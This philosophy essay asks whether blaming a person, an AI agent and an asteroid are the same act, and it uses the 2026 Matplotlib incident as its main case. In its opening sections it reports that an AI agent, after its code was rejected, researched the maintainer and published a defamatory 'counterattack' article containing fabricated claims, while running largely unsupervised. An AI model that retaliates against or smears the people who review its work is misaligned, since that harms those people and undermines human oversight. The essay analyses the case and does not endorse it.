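# Blaming a machine, blaming a person and blaming an asteroid

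## The question and three cases

Blame is a response that traces something bad to a source. People blame one another for lies, broken promises and careless driving. They also blame frost for a failed harvest and a worn brake for a crash, and lately they have begun to blame computer programs that act with little supervision, such as self-driving cars and the AI agents that write code and publish text. The word "blame" may not name the same act in all these cases. It is also unclear whether people who blame a machine in earnest have noticed something about the machine or have only shown something about themselves.

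This report compares three cases of harm. In the first, a programmer offers code to a volunteer software project, a maintainer rejects it, and the programmer publishes an article that calls the maintainer prejudiced and insecure and gets several facts wrong. In the second, an AI agent publishes the article instead. In the third, an asteroid destroys the maintainer's empty house. The programmer and the asteroid are invented for comparison, but the AI agent is real and published its article in February 2026.

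### The Matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. Part of the work is judging pull requests, which are code changes proposed by outsiders. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), AI coding tools had brought a surge of poor submissions, and the project had adopted a rule that a human must take responsibility for any new code and show that they understand it.

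The trouble began with a pull request from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, a program in which a language model issues commands, reads the results and continues, whereas a chatbot only answers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running such agents on one's own computer, which was then about two weeks old. The pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files, and the agent reported a speed-up of 36%. Shambaugh closed the request. As the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out, the task was labelled "Good first issue", and the project reserved such tasks for human beginners. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself and had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever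 contributed it.

The agent recorded what it did next in a public log, MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up of his. It then wrote what it called a "scathing blog post", published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed pull request. These steps appear in the log under the heading "Counterattack". The article, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long. It attributed the rejection to prejudice and fear of being replaced, and described Shambaugh as protecting a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented made-up details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed up and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

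The operator who had set up the agent came forward anonymously some days later. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, and used models from several companies in turn. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, open pull requests and blog often about the work, and let it schedule most of this itself. When it reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. After the complaints began, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional".

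OpenClaw agents also have a file called SOUL.md, which describes in plain English the character the model is to adopt. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

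It remains uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the piece while posing as an AI or produced it by prompting an AI by hand in a chat session. His best evidence for the first possibility is a record of the account's activity that he compiled with a reader's help. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was running but, as Shambaugh accepts, much weaker evidence that nobody had told it to retaliate. The only testimony on that point comes from an anonymous person with a motive to play down their part. 404 Media was more cautious than Shambaugh. Its *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI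 Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to "the alleged AI agent" and notes that people had recently passed off their own posts as the work of AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

### Whom people blamed

Shambaugh replied to the agent on the closed pull request. He offered it patience and asked for the same in return, called the article wholly inappropriate, and said that such personal attacks would normally lead to a ban. He also held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. In his blog post, he wrote that the deployer is responsible "in theory", but that in practice nobody could find out who that was. He wrote to that unknown person, "I'm not upset". He found it "funny, almost endearing" to see AI agents get angry, but thought terror was the appropriate emotional response to the affair.

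Other people were less forgiving of the operator. Schneider (2026), in *The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting*, wanted the person responsible to take responsibility "Personally" and everyone to stop treating electronic gadgets as if they were people. Two readers of Shambaugh's blog agreed that the operator was at fault but differed over how directly the operator had caused the harm. One compared what the operator did to pulling a trigger without looking, while the other thought it closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it.

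Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, blamed the people who build AI systems. *Rogue AI is already here* cites the incident as one of three in quick succession and argues that building systems that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment, for which prosecution should be "on the table". Many other people blamed Shambaugh, who estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

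A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that an AI can no more assume responsibility than a typewriter can, so the human is responsible and should bear the blame, "if any". That qualification matters because the conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. An asteroid cannot assume responsibility either, and when one lands on a house there is usually no human to blame. The operator is a candidate for blame because they gave loose instructions, refused to be consulted and left the agent running for six days after the article appeared. Blaming the operator for these things leaves open whether the machine is also to blame, since two parties can share the blame for one harm. *No One to Blame* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that nobody ends up answerable. It applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw's documentation,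 Shambaugh's report and a security study, looking for conditions that make an AI system unaccountable. Where it found no sign of a condition, it recorded "not detected" rather than "absent", which was sensible given that it had only three public sources.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Some commenters argued about the program itself. One saw "a conscious mind having feelings" and took the apology as an acceptance of responsibility. Another considered such programs victims. A third told Shambaugh that there was "NO ONE THERE". These remarks involve two separate questions. One is whether the program is what philosophers call a moral agent, a being that can do right or wrong and be responsible for it. The other is whether it is a moral patient, a being that can be wronged.

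An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. A newborn baby is only a moral patient. Anyone who hurts it for fun wrongs it, but the baby does no wrong by screaming all night, because it has no grasp of what it might owe to anybody. Most people would say the same of dogs. The asteroid is neither an agent nor a patient. There is no clear example in nature of a moral agent that is not a moral patient, but we can describe a being that understands the rules that apply to it and can act on them, while nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it. People dispute whether this description is coherent, since one might think that nobody could understand why cruelty is wrong without being able to suffer. Still, the two capacities are different, and evidence that a machine has one would not settle whether it has the other. The reader who saw the agent as a victim could be right even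 if the agent was incapable of wrongdoing.

Computing terms can mislead here. "Agent" in "AI agent" means only that the program takes actions. "Autonomous" also has a technical meaning, whose history an article on AIhub traces. For Kant, autonomy is the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, while for engineers it is the ability to run without a human directing each step. Shambaugh's 75% is a figure for autonomy in the engineers' sense, not the chance that the program was a moral agent.

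### One phrase for all three

"The programmer is to blame for the smear", "the AI agent is to blame for the smear" and "the asteroid is to blame for the loss of the house" are all good English. Speakers also seriously say that frost or bad wiring is to blame, even though "is to blame", read literally, looks like "is to be blamed", which sounds like a verdict on what something deserves.

"To blame" seems to have the same thin meaning for an asteroid as for a person, roughly that the bad outcome traces back to the thing named. A common test for ambiguity is to make a single use of a word apply to two things at once. "He took his hat and his leave" is comic because "took" has a different sense with each object. "The asteroid and the builder who skimped on the roof are both to blame" has no such effect.

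People can use a sentence to do different things without changing its meaning. "It's cold in here" means the same thing whether the speaker is reading out a thermometer or asking a guest to shut the window. Similarly, a person who says that something is to blame may be naming a cause, reporting that a part failed, or expressing resentment. Resentment is one of what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, which are responses to other people's good or ill will.

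Other expressions apply less widely. It sounds odd to forgive an asteroid or to demand an apology from it, while the agent did issue an apology. But a program that produces English will sometimes produce apologies, so when we naturally say that the agent "apologised", we are describing its output and leaving open what, if anything, lay behind it.

### Four questions about any case of blame

Arguments over whether people "really" blame machines tend to run together four questions:

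- Which attitude does the speaker have? It could be resentment, fear or disappointment, or the speaker could be calmly stating a cause.
- Is the attitude fitting? An attitude is fitting when its object really has the features that the attitude presents it as having. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider is not fitting.
- Is it useful to hold the attitude, or to express it?
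- What is the occurrence of the attitude evidence for?

People can resent something that doesn't merit resentment, just as they can be terrified of a harmless spider. Suppose the owner of the ruined house curses a piece of the asteroid every morning for a month, with real bitterness. The owner does resent the rock, even though the resentment doesn't fit because the rock has done nothing to merit it. For the same reason, the fact that people resent a machine doesn't show that the machine has earned it.

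Shambaugh's remaining 5% connects the cases of the programmer and the AI agent. A reader might be furious with whoever wrote the article without knowing whether it was a person or a program. That anger is directed at someone who could have known better if a human typed the article, but perhaps not if a program produced it unprompted. The anger is the same either way, and learning the truth would show only whether it was fitting.

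Whether blame is useful is also a separate question from whether it fits. Shambaugh wrote his reply to the agent mostly to help future agents that read the page learn how to behave, which makes sense even if no agent has ever deserved blame. Blame does seem to fit the operator, going by the operator's own account of events, but it could do little to correct someone nobody could identify. It was both fitting and useful in a side episode, in which the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and Shambaugh thought they understood whom to be unhappy with and how to apply justified pressure.

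Blame can be evidence of what caused a harm without being evidence that the cause had a mind. The homeowner's curses are a fairly good sign that an asteroid hit the house, but no sign that it meant to. Blame can also mislead about who did wrong. Shambaugh noticed that commenters who sided with the agent had generally come by a direct link to its blog, while those who had read his account or the full discussion on the pull request generally didn't side with it. If he is right, whom these readers blamed depended a good deal on which page they opened first. But this is one man's impression of comments about himself, and people who follow a link to an AI's blog may already be more inclined to side with it.

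## What people do when they blame an asteroid or a broken part

If the owner of the ruined house says the asteroid is to blame, the owner probably means only that the asteroid destroyed it. This is causal blame, which means saying that something caused a bad outcome without criticizing that thing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the relation between such a cause and its outcome "causal responsibility". In his example, a drought was responsible for a famine, meaning only that the drought caused it.

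Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to separate this causal use of "responsible" from others. *Hart on Responsibility* begins its review of his scheme with the same story. As captain, the man is responsible for everyone on board, because that is his job. He drinks every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, because he causes it. Doctors consider him responsible for his actions, meaning he is sane, and the courts hold him responsible, meaning he is liable to punishment and damages. The captain says the winter storms were responsible. A storm has no duties, cannot be sane or insane, and cannot be punished or made to pay damages, so his claim can only be causal. It is still a serious claim, and it is a fairly good defence if the storms would have sunk the ship under a sober captain too.

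*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's senses of responsibility to AI and treats causal responsibility as the most general, since events and facts can have it as well as people, institutions and machines. It suggests a test by which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. The asteroid's path, the position of the house and the weakness of ordinary roofs were together enough to destroy the house, but no two of them would have been enough. By this test, the position of the house is as much a cause as the asteroid. Yet hardly anyone would blame the house for where it stood, so people who blame something must be doing more than applying the test.

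### Picking one cause out of many

John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that speakers had no right to pick out one of them as the cause. Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré disagreed. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, they argued that courts rely on a distinction people already draw in ordinary life between causes and "mere conditions", and that this distinction is often one of fact, not legal policy. In the usual example, a spark causes a fire and the oxygen in the room is a mere condition.

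In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) try to explain how people make this distinction. In one of their cases, a receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them but professors are not, although professors often do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. The two contributed equally to the shortage, but participants in an earlier experiment by Knobe agreed more strongly that the professor caused the problem (an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than that the assistant did (2.8).

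Hitchcock and Knobe explain the gap by how people imagine alternatives. After something goes wrong, people consider only a few of the ways it could have gone differently. They tend to imagine something normal in place of something abnormal, and if that would have prevented the bad outcome, they call the abnormal thing the cause. A thing can be abnormal because it is rare, because it breaks a moral or institutional rule, or because it is not working as it should. Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine these into a single sense of how normal something is.

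The habit is useful because it directs attention to what is worth changing. Anyone who wants pens on the desk next week could stop the professor from taking them or deprive the assistant of them, and stopping the professor is plainly better. The asteroid fits this account too, even though nobody could have stopped it, because the habit only has to be useful in general, not every time. People blame the asteroid because asteroids rarely hit houses, while houses stand on their plots every day. But suppose a government had paid an observatory to watch for asteroids and deflect them, and the staff had slept through the approach. Many speakers would then blame the observatory, even though the asteroid did the same damage.

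This may also explain part of the quarrel over Matplotlib. Two people could agree on every step of what happened and still blame different people, depending on which step they find odd. Someone who thinks it odd for a project to refuse working code blames Shambaugh for refusing it, while someone who thinks it odd to leave an agent running unsupervised blames the operator.

Another explanation of the pen result is that participants may have first blamed the professor, in the full sense in which people blame one another for wrongdoing, and that this blame then influenced their answer about causes. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this with cases where a norm is broken but nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one, a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist also approves it, and the patient recovers. Participants agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9)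 than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, and participants may have disapproved of the doctor's recklessness even though the patient recovered.

Their other case involves no people. A machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch it and the red wire isn't, but one day both do. Agreement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, against 2.7 for the black wire's. The study had 3,422 participants, and the 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern, at 5.3 and 3.5. Hitchcock and Knobe remark that no one could literally blame the red wire. An electrician might still say "the red wire is to blame", but they mean personal blame, the kind that people direct at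 one another for wrongdoing. The result is good evidence that people can single out a cause without blaming it in that sense.

Speakers also name causes for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes predicting, explaining what has already happened, and determining how far someone is responsible for it. Someone who blames an asteroid is usually explaining, but someone who blames the observatory may be both explaining and assigning responsibility. A listener can therefore easily mistake an explanation for an accusation, or the reverse.

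### Reporting a fault

An electrician who blames the red wire is naming a cause, but also saying that the wire was in the wrong place. To report a fault is to say that something failed to work as it was meant to, which requires a standard of proper working. A brake has such a standard because engineers design brakes to stop cars. Parts of living things seem to have one too, which is why doctors can say that a heart is failing, although philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from.

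An asteroid has no standard to meet, so it can't be defective, or at least no one has a use for the idea. If it arrives an hour later than astronomers predicted, the mistake is in the prediction. Someone might use a fragment as a doorstop and complain that it is a bad one, but they would be judging it by a job they gave it after it fell.

Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, tested whether people treat a faulty part differently from a person who does wrong. Participants read about a vending machine in a university department. Two of its three levers dispense pencils, while the third dispenses an eraser and often a broken pencil too. Professor Smith always pulls the red lever and an assistant always pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, the professor is breaking a rule by taking pencils. In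 another, the professor breaks no rule and only wants an eraser, but the red lever is faulty. Some participants said who caused the problem, and others said what caused it.

When the professor had broken the rule, participants tended to pick the professor over the assistant but had no such preference between the levers. When the red lever was faulty, they tended to pick it over the black one but had no such preference between the people. The faulty lever went wrong regularly, and the researchers checked that participants didn't think its failures were unlikely. So the lever stood out because it failed to do what it was for, even though its failures weren't unusual. The researchers excluded 145 of their 403 participants, more than a third, for wrong answers to questions about the story, but they report that the key results hold under looser criteria.

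Other psychologists have suggested that "cause" is ambiguous and sometimes means "is morally responsible for". That could explain why people pick the professor, but not why they pick the lever, since nobody thinks levers have moral responsibilities. The experiment fits better with a single idea of cause that people combine with different standards, moral ones for professors and functional ones for levers. It doesn't rule out that "cause" is sometimes ambiguous when people are talking about other people.

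A brake can also fail without causing harm, as when the car rolls gently into a hedge. A brake that works perfectly can still send a car into a skid on ice, and the driver may then say that the brake was to blame without meaning that it was faulty.

A machine may differ from an asteroid only in being an artefact that can fail. Someone who finds it silly to blame an asteroid but sensible to blame a self-driving car may think they have noticed something about the car's mind, when they have only noticed that the car had a job and did it badly. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems can have tasks, which engineers usually set for them, but not moral or legal duties. We can still report a fault when a system without duties fails at its task.

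It is harder to say whether MJ Rathbun was faulty than whether a car's brakes were, because people seldom have to specify whose standard they are judging brakes by. The article about Shambaugh violated the agent's instruction not to be an asshole, but it was arguably close to what the operator had asked for with the instruction not to back down. The companies that trained the underlying models presumably had standards of their own, so anyone who calls such an agent defective needs to say whose standard they are using.

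### From asteroids to corporations

A self-driving car differs from an asteroid in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which difference matters, so it helps to look at cases in between. A brake, unlike an asteroid, has a function. A thermostat also responds to information. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It can therefore be wrong about something, which a brake can't. For example, a thermostat in a draught will register cold in a warm room. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs. One need not agree with him to accept that a thermostat can fail in a way that a brake can't.

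Unlike a thermostat, a dog has feelings and wants and can learn from a scolding, so scolding it may do some good and may also be cruel. Some legal codes have gone much further than scolding. *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, describes a religious law of ancient Persia that treated a mad dog that bit someone without barking as a premeditated attacker. The punishment began with the loss of its ears. The article also records that medieval church lawyers already objected to punishing animals under the law of God. They argued that most animals had no intelligence and could not have made a compact with the God who gave the law, so punishing them under it was unjust.

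Dogs lack the ability to answer for themselves, according to the legal philosopher Gardner (2008) in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*. Gardner calls this ability basic responsibility. A being has it if it can reply to "Why did you do that?" with a justification or an excuse, even a poor one. Babies and small toddlers don't have it either. But a child, unlike a dog, soon begins to ask why, learns to expect the same question from others, and becomes answerable for more and more of what it does. A parent who asks a two-year-old "Why did you hit her?" may be teaching the child how such conversations go, without expecting much of a reply.

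By Gardner's test, an adult can also briefly be in the same position as the asteroid. If someone shoves a man so hard that he falls and knocks over a third person, and he could do nothing to prevent it as he fell, then he is a cause of the injury but has nothing to justify or excuse. He is still answerable in general, but not for that injury.

A corporation can answer for itself, at least through the people who speak for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animals and natural events can be causes in modern law, but only human beings and bodies with legal personality, such as states and corporations, can be held responsible. Courts fine companies without anyone supposing that the companies feel pain. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) chose corporations as a middle case between people and machines because people treat them as able to act, intend and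 deserve blame, even though corporations don't obviously have all the mental traits that blame seems to require.

The comparison is weak because corporations contain people. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately that of its members. If they are right, someone who blames an oil company for a spill is blaming human beings through the company, and that blame would unsurprisingly make sense. A machine has makers and users, but they are not its members.

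The features that matter to blame don't accumulate in a fixed order across these cases. A company can explain its actions and a dog can't, yet the dog feels pain and the company has no feelings apart from those of its staff. A machine could likewise resemble a company in one respect and a brake in most others. MJ Rathbun wrote paragraphs explaining what it did, which no toddler could do, but that doesn't place it above toddlers in any general order of blameworthiness.

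### Kicking the table

People sometimes blame an object out of anger rather than to identify a cause. Someone who stubs a toe on a table may swear at it and kick it, even though nothing is wrong with the table.

In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse called actions of this kind "arational". Her examples include kicking a door that won't shut, gouging out the eyes in a portrait of a hated person, ruffling a child's hair out of affection, and rolling in the clothes of a dead husband or wife. People do these things intentionally but with no further purpose, only because they are in the grip of an emotion. The person who kicks the door, for example, does not believe that the kick will make it shut.

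Hursthouse meant these cases as a problem for a view that goes back to David Hume, on which people act because they want something and believe that the action will help them get it. A thirsty person walks to the tap because they want water and believe it is there. Defenders of Hume's view replied that suitable desires and beliefs also explain the kick, such as a desire to let off steam. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, reject this reply because they think such combinations of desire and belief are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. Like Hursthouse, they hold that an emotion can explain an intentional action by itself. Other philosophers think the kick has a different kind of purpose, which is to express how bad the situation feels.

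Hume's defenders can say that a person kicks a table out of a wish for relief, and Scarantino and Nielsen can say that the person does it out of anger alone. Neither explanation requires the person to think that the table did anything wrong, so we can learn very little from the kick about what the person believes about tables.

It might still tell us something about how the table seemed to them. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite conflicting with the person's own beliefs. A visitor on the glass floor of a tower may be certain that it will hold and still be terrified. If fear were simply a judgement that one is in danger, the visitor would have to believe both that the floor is safe and that it isn't. Many philosophers prefer to compare such emotions to optical illusions, in which two lines still look unequal after one has measured them and found them equal.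 In the same way, the table could seem hostile for a second or two to someone who never believed it was.

Pain makes it natural for the person who kicks the table to say "that stupid table", but this may be only causal blame expressed by swearing. Whether there is more to it depends on what the person is angry about. Suppose they learn that a flatmate moved the table in the dark. If their anger shifts straight to the flatmate, the table was probably only the nearest target. If kicking a cushion would have served just as well, they were letting off steam. Most people who kick a table soon forget about it. The homeowner who curses the piece of asteroid every day is different, because they are angry at that particular rock, as though it had wronged them, and another stone would not do.

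### Objects on trial

Ancient Athens tried objects in court, a practice that can't be explained as a momentary loss of temper. A court near the Prytaneum, the town hall, heard cases against unknown killers, against animals, and against stones, beams and pieces of iron that had fallen on someone and killed them. According to *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, Athenian murder trials took place in the open air so that the judges would not catch the pollution of the killing by sharing a roof with the accused. Plato's *Laws*, which drew largely on existing Athenian law, required the victim's next of kin to appoint a neighbour as judge and to cast the guilty object beyond the border. Plato made an exception for thunderbolts and other deadly objects sent by the gods. The invented asteroid would not have been tried, because it killed nobody and fell from the sky.

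Athenians took the choice of defendant seriously. The orator Antiphon wrote about a case in which a javelin struck and killed a boy who was watching practice. The boy, the thrower or the javelin might be to blame, and the case would go to the Prytaneum only if the javelin was. Plutarch reports that the statesman Pericles and the philosopher Protagoras once spent a whole day arguing over such a question.

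The most famous object to be put on trial was a bronze statue of the athlete Theagenes on the island of Thasos. Pausanias writes in *Description of Greece* (translated 1918), a travel guide from the second century AD, that after Theagenes died, an old enemy flogged the statue every night until it fell on him and killed him. The man's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians dropped it into the sea. Pausanias says they were following Draco, the early Athenian lawgiver, who had prescribed banishment even for lifeless things that fell and killed someone.

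On one reading of such trials, people believed the object was guilty. *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things* says that this belief was certainly behind the trials of things, and traces it to an early stage of Greek religion that saw life in rivers and trees. That confidence seems misplaced, because the argument assumes that early peoples thought like children, and the same article accepts that the trials were ceremonial throughout recorded Greek history. Better evidence comes from Pausanias, who reports a belief that objects had sometimes punished people of their own accord, and gives the sword of the Persian king Cambyses as an example. Lionetti's (2026) dissertation, *Processo agli oggetti, agli animali e contro ignoti, in Grecia*, also takes the idea of answerable objects seriously. It argues that historians have wrongly treated the court as marginal, and that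 the Greek notion of *thymos*, roughly spirit or temper, let Athenians attribute deeds to nonhuman things.

A second interpretation is that the trials were ritual cleansing. The Greeks thought that a killing, even an unintended one, polluted the community and would bring plague or drought if nobody dealt with it. A polluted object needs removing, as a contaminated one does, even if it meant no harm. The case of the bronze ox at Olympia supports this interpretation. A small boy playing under the ox stood up suddenly and fatally injured his head on its belly. The local people wanted to remove the ox and try it, but the oracle told them to leave it in place and perform the purification customary after an involuntary killing.

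Athens also held a yearly trial at the Dipolieia, a festival of Zeus at which a priest killed an ox. The article *Athens, Kylon, and the Dipolieia* (2011) interprets the trial as a search for the source of pollution, and the judgement itself as the purification. In Pausanias's version, the court tried the axe and acquitted it. The axe had struck the ox, so the court can't have been deciding whether it was a cause of the death. But the court had repeated the same verdict for centuries, so the acquittal is weak evidence of what anyone believed about axes.

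Cleansing seems the better explanation of most of the Athenian evidence, but the story of Theagenes doesn't fit it easily. After the Thasians threw his statue into the sea, their land became barren, and it recovered only when fishermen netted the statue and the people put it back. The statue also depicted a celebrated man, and his enemy had flogged it as though flogging Theagenes himself, so the Thasians may have thought of it as more than bronze.

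People may start such a practice without believing in guilt or fearing pollution. *The art of losing*, an essay by a criminal lawyer in the European Review of Books, describes a persistent urge to blame in criminal law, so strong that people will invent a culprit where none exists. Its chief example is a sow that a French court sentenced to mutilation and hanging in 1386 for killing a child. The idea is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't explain why the Athenians tried stones and exempted thunderbolts.

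Compensation doesn't explain the Athenian trials well, because a beam thrown over the border was of no use to the victim's family. It better explains why many ancient European laws required the owner of an animal that did harm to hand it over to the injured party, although *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things* considers that practice retaliation. It explains the English deodand better still. The name comes from the Latin for a thing to be given to God. From the Middle Ages until 1846, an object or animal that caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown, in theory for pious uses. A coroner's jury valued it, and the owner could usually pay that sum and keep it.

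The Crown had no duty to give the money from a deodand to the victim's family, so for most of its history the deodand was not strictly compensation. Railways changed how juries used it. After a train crash at Sonning killed several passengers in 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000, which looks much more like a penalty on the railway company than a judgment against the engine. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and gave families the right to sue for damages when a relative was killed through someone else's fault.

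## What blaming a person consists of

Suppose the programmer who published the smear apologises a year later, and the maintainer forgives them. The maintainer stops blaming the programmer but still believes they caused the harm. As the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi pointed out, without that belief there would be nothing to forgive. Personal blame is therefore more than causal blame, since it can end while causal blame continues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), almost all philosophers who discuss blame ignore the causal kind or mention it only to set it aside. They disagree about what else personal blame involves.

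Much of the disagreement goes back to Strawson's lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson described the feelings and expectations that surround blame, though he said little about blame by name. Many later accounts build on his description or react against it.

### The demand for goodwill

Strawson wanted to settle a dispute over determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people do. Those he called optimists held that determinism did not threaten blame and punishment, because these practices regulate behaviour effectively whether or not determinism is true. Pessimists replied that a practice can be effective without anyone deserving it, and that nobody could deserve blame if determinism were true. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists had left something out, but he thought it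 was how people ordinarily feel about one another, which has nothing to do with determinism.

In his main example, someone treads on his hand. It may hurt as much if the person did it by accident while trying to help him as if they did it out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt in a way he won't resent the accident. People care what attitude an action shows as well as what it does to them. Sometimes the attitude is nearly the whole injury, as with a deliberate snub. The maintainer could still have reason to resent the smear even if it didn't affect their work or reputation.

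Strawson thought resentment rests on people's demand for some goodwill or regard from those they deal with. How much they demand depends on the relationship, so a brother who forgets a birthday may cause offence where a colleague would not. In Strawson's view, to make this demand is to be prone to feelings, such as resentment, about whether others meet it. People can fail to meet it without malice. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, includes indifference among the qualities of will that reactive attitudes respond to, so the maintainer could resent a programmer who bore no grudge but didn't bother to check the facts.

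Resentment is the injured person's response. A stranger who reads the smear may feel indignation on the maintainer's behalf, and the programmer may come to feel guilt. Strawson thought these feelings had a common root, and that we could barely imagine someone who resented every slight to themselves but felt nothing about wrongs to anyone else. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about the lecture, gives a general formula in which a reactive attitude is one person's reaction to what they take to be the quality of a second person's will toward a third. In resentment the first and third people are the same, and in guilt the first and second are. When the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to organise the reactive attitudes more tightly, Strawson answered that it didn't seem to matter if no strict definition was available.

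### Excuses and exemptions

People try to dispel resentment with pleas. Strawson's most influential idea was to sort these pleas into two groups, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces these terms to Gary Watson.

"I didn't know", "I was pushed" and "they left me no alternative" are excuses. Suppose the programmer took the false claims in good faith from a source anyone would have trusted. The claims are still false and harmful, but they don't show contempt for the maintainer. The maintainer can accept the excuse without changing their view of what sort of being the programmer is, because the demand for goodwill still applied to the programmer, who met it in this case.

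"He's only a child" is an exemption. If the author of the smear turns out to be nine years old, or to have a severe delusion in which the maintainer is sending coded threats, the ill will may have been real, but the discovery changes whether the maintainer can expect the usual regard from this author at all. Excuses and exemptions differ in how they apply to a second, deliberate insult. Someone who accepted an excuse for the first insult would resent the second as much as anyone else's, whereas an exemption would cover the second too, for as long as the author's condition lasted. Strawson also counted pleas such as "he wasn't himself" and "he has been under great strain" as exemptions, but he thought them less important because they concern a normal person in abnormal circumstances.

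When people exempt someone, they tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, disgust, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson observed that one can fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with them. So someone could feel the terror that Shambaugh thought appropriate to the Matplotlib incident while taking a wholly objective attitude to the agent.

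People can also take this attitude to ordinary adults. A maintainer worn out by arguments might stop answering the programmer's complaints and start studying what triggers them. Strawson thought this attitude was a useful refuge, but that nobody could keep it up for long or with everyone.

He admitted that his contrast was crude and gave two cases that belong partly to each side. Parents of a young child are partly training it and partly responding to it in earnest, and the balance shifts as the child grows. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary resentment of a patient, but the treatment aims to make that suspension unnecessary.

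The example of the child also supports Strawson's conclusion about determinism. People hold children responsible for more as they grow up, but not because their behaviour gradually stops having causes. Something else must therefore exempt young children, and Strawson took this to be an incapacity for ordinary adult relationships. The philosopher Paul Russell objected that determinism, if true, might show that normal adults also lack a capacity that matters, even though it couldn't show that everyone is abnormal. That is a fair objection to Strawson's optimism about blame, but it doesn't undermine his distinction between excuses and exemptions.

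### Judging and resenting

On the simplest account, blame is a judgement. J. J. C. Smart compared moral criticism to grading apples, and thought that blame was a bad grade that also implied the person was responsible. Someone who writes in a reference that a young philosopher's prose is poor gives a bad grade without blaming anyone. Michael Zimmerman described the judgement as finding a debit in a person's moral ledger. For Hieronymi, it is a judgement that the person has shown ill will.

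Hieronymi's best argument starts from how much being blamed matters to people, even when the blamer is perfectly calm. If blame were a judgement plus an emotion, she argues, the emotion would add only some unpleasant disturbance, which seems too slight to explain why blame matters so much. The programmer is troubled by the maintainer's judgement that they are malicious.

But people can make the judgement without blaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a criminal who recognises that an accomplice has done something terrible but admires the skill and nerve it took. A horrified outsider makes the same judgement and blames the accomplice, while the criminal does not. People can also blame without making the judgement, as Hanna Pickard has argued. For example, a widow may blame her husband for dying while knowing that he did nothing wrong.

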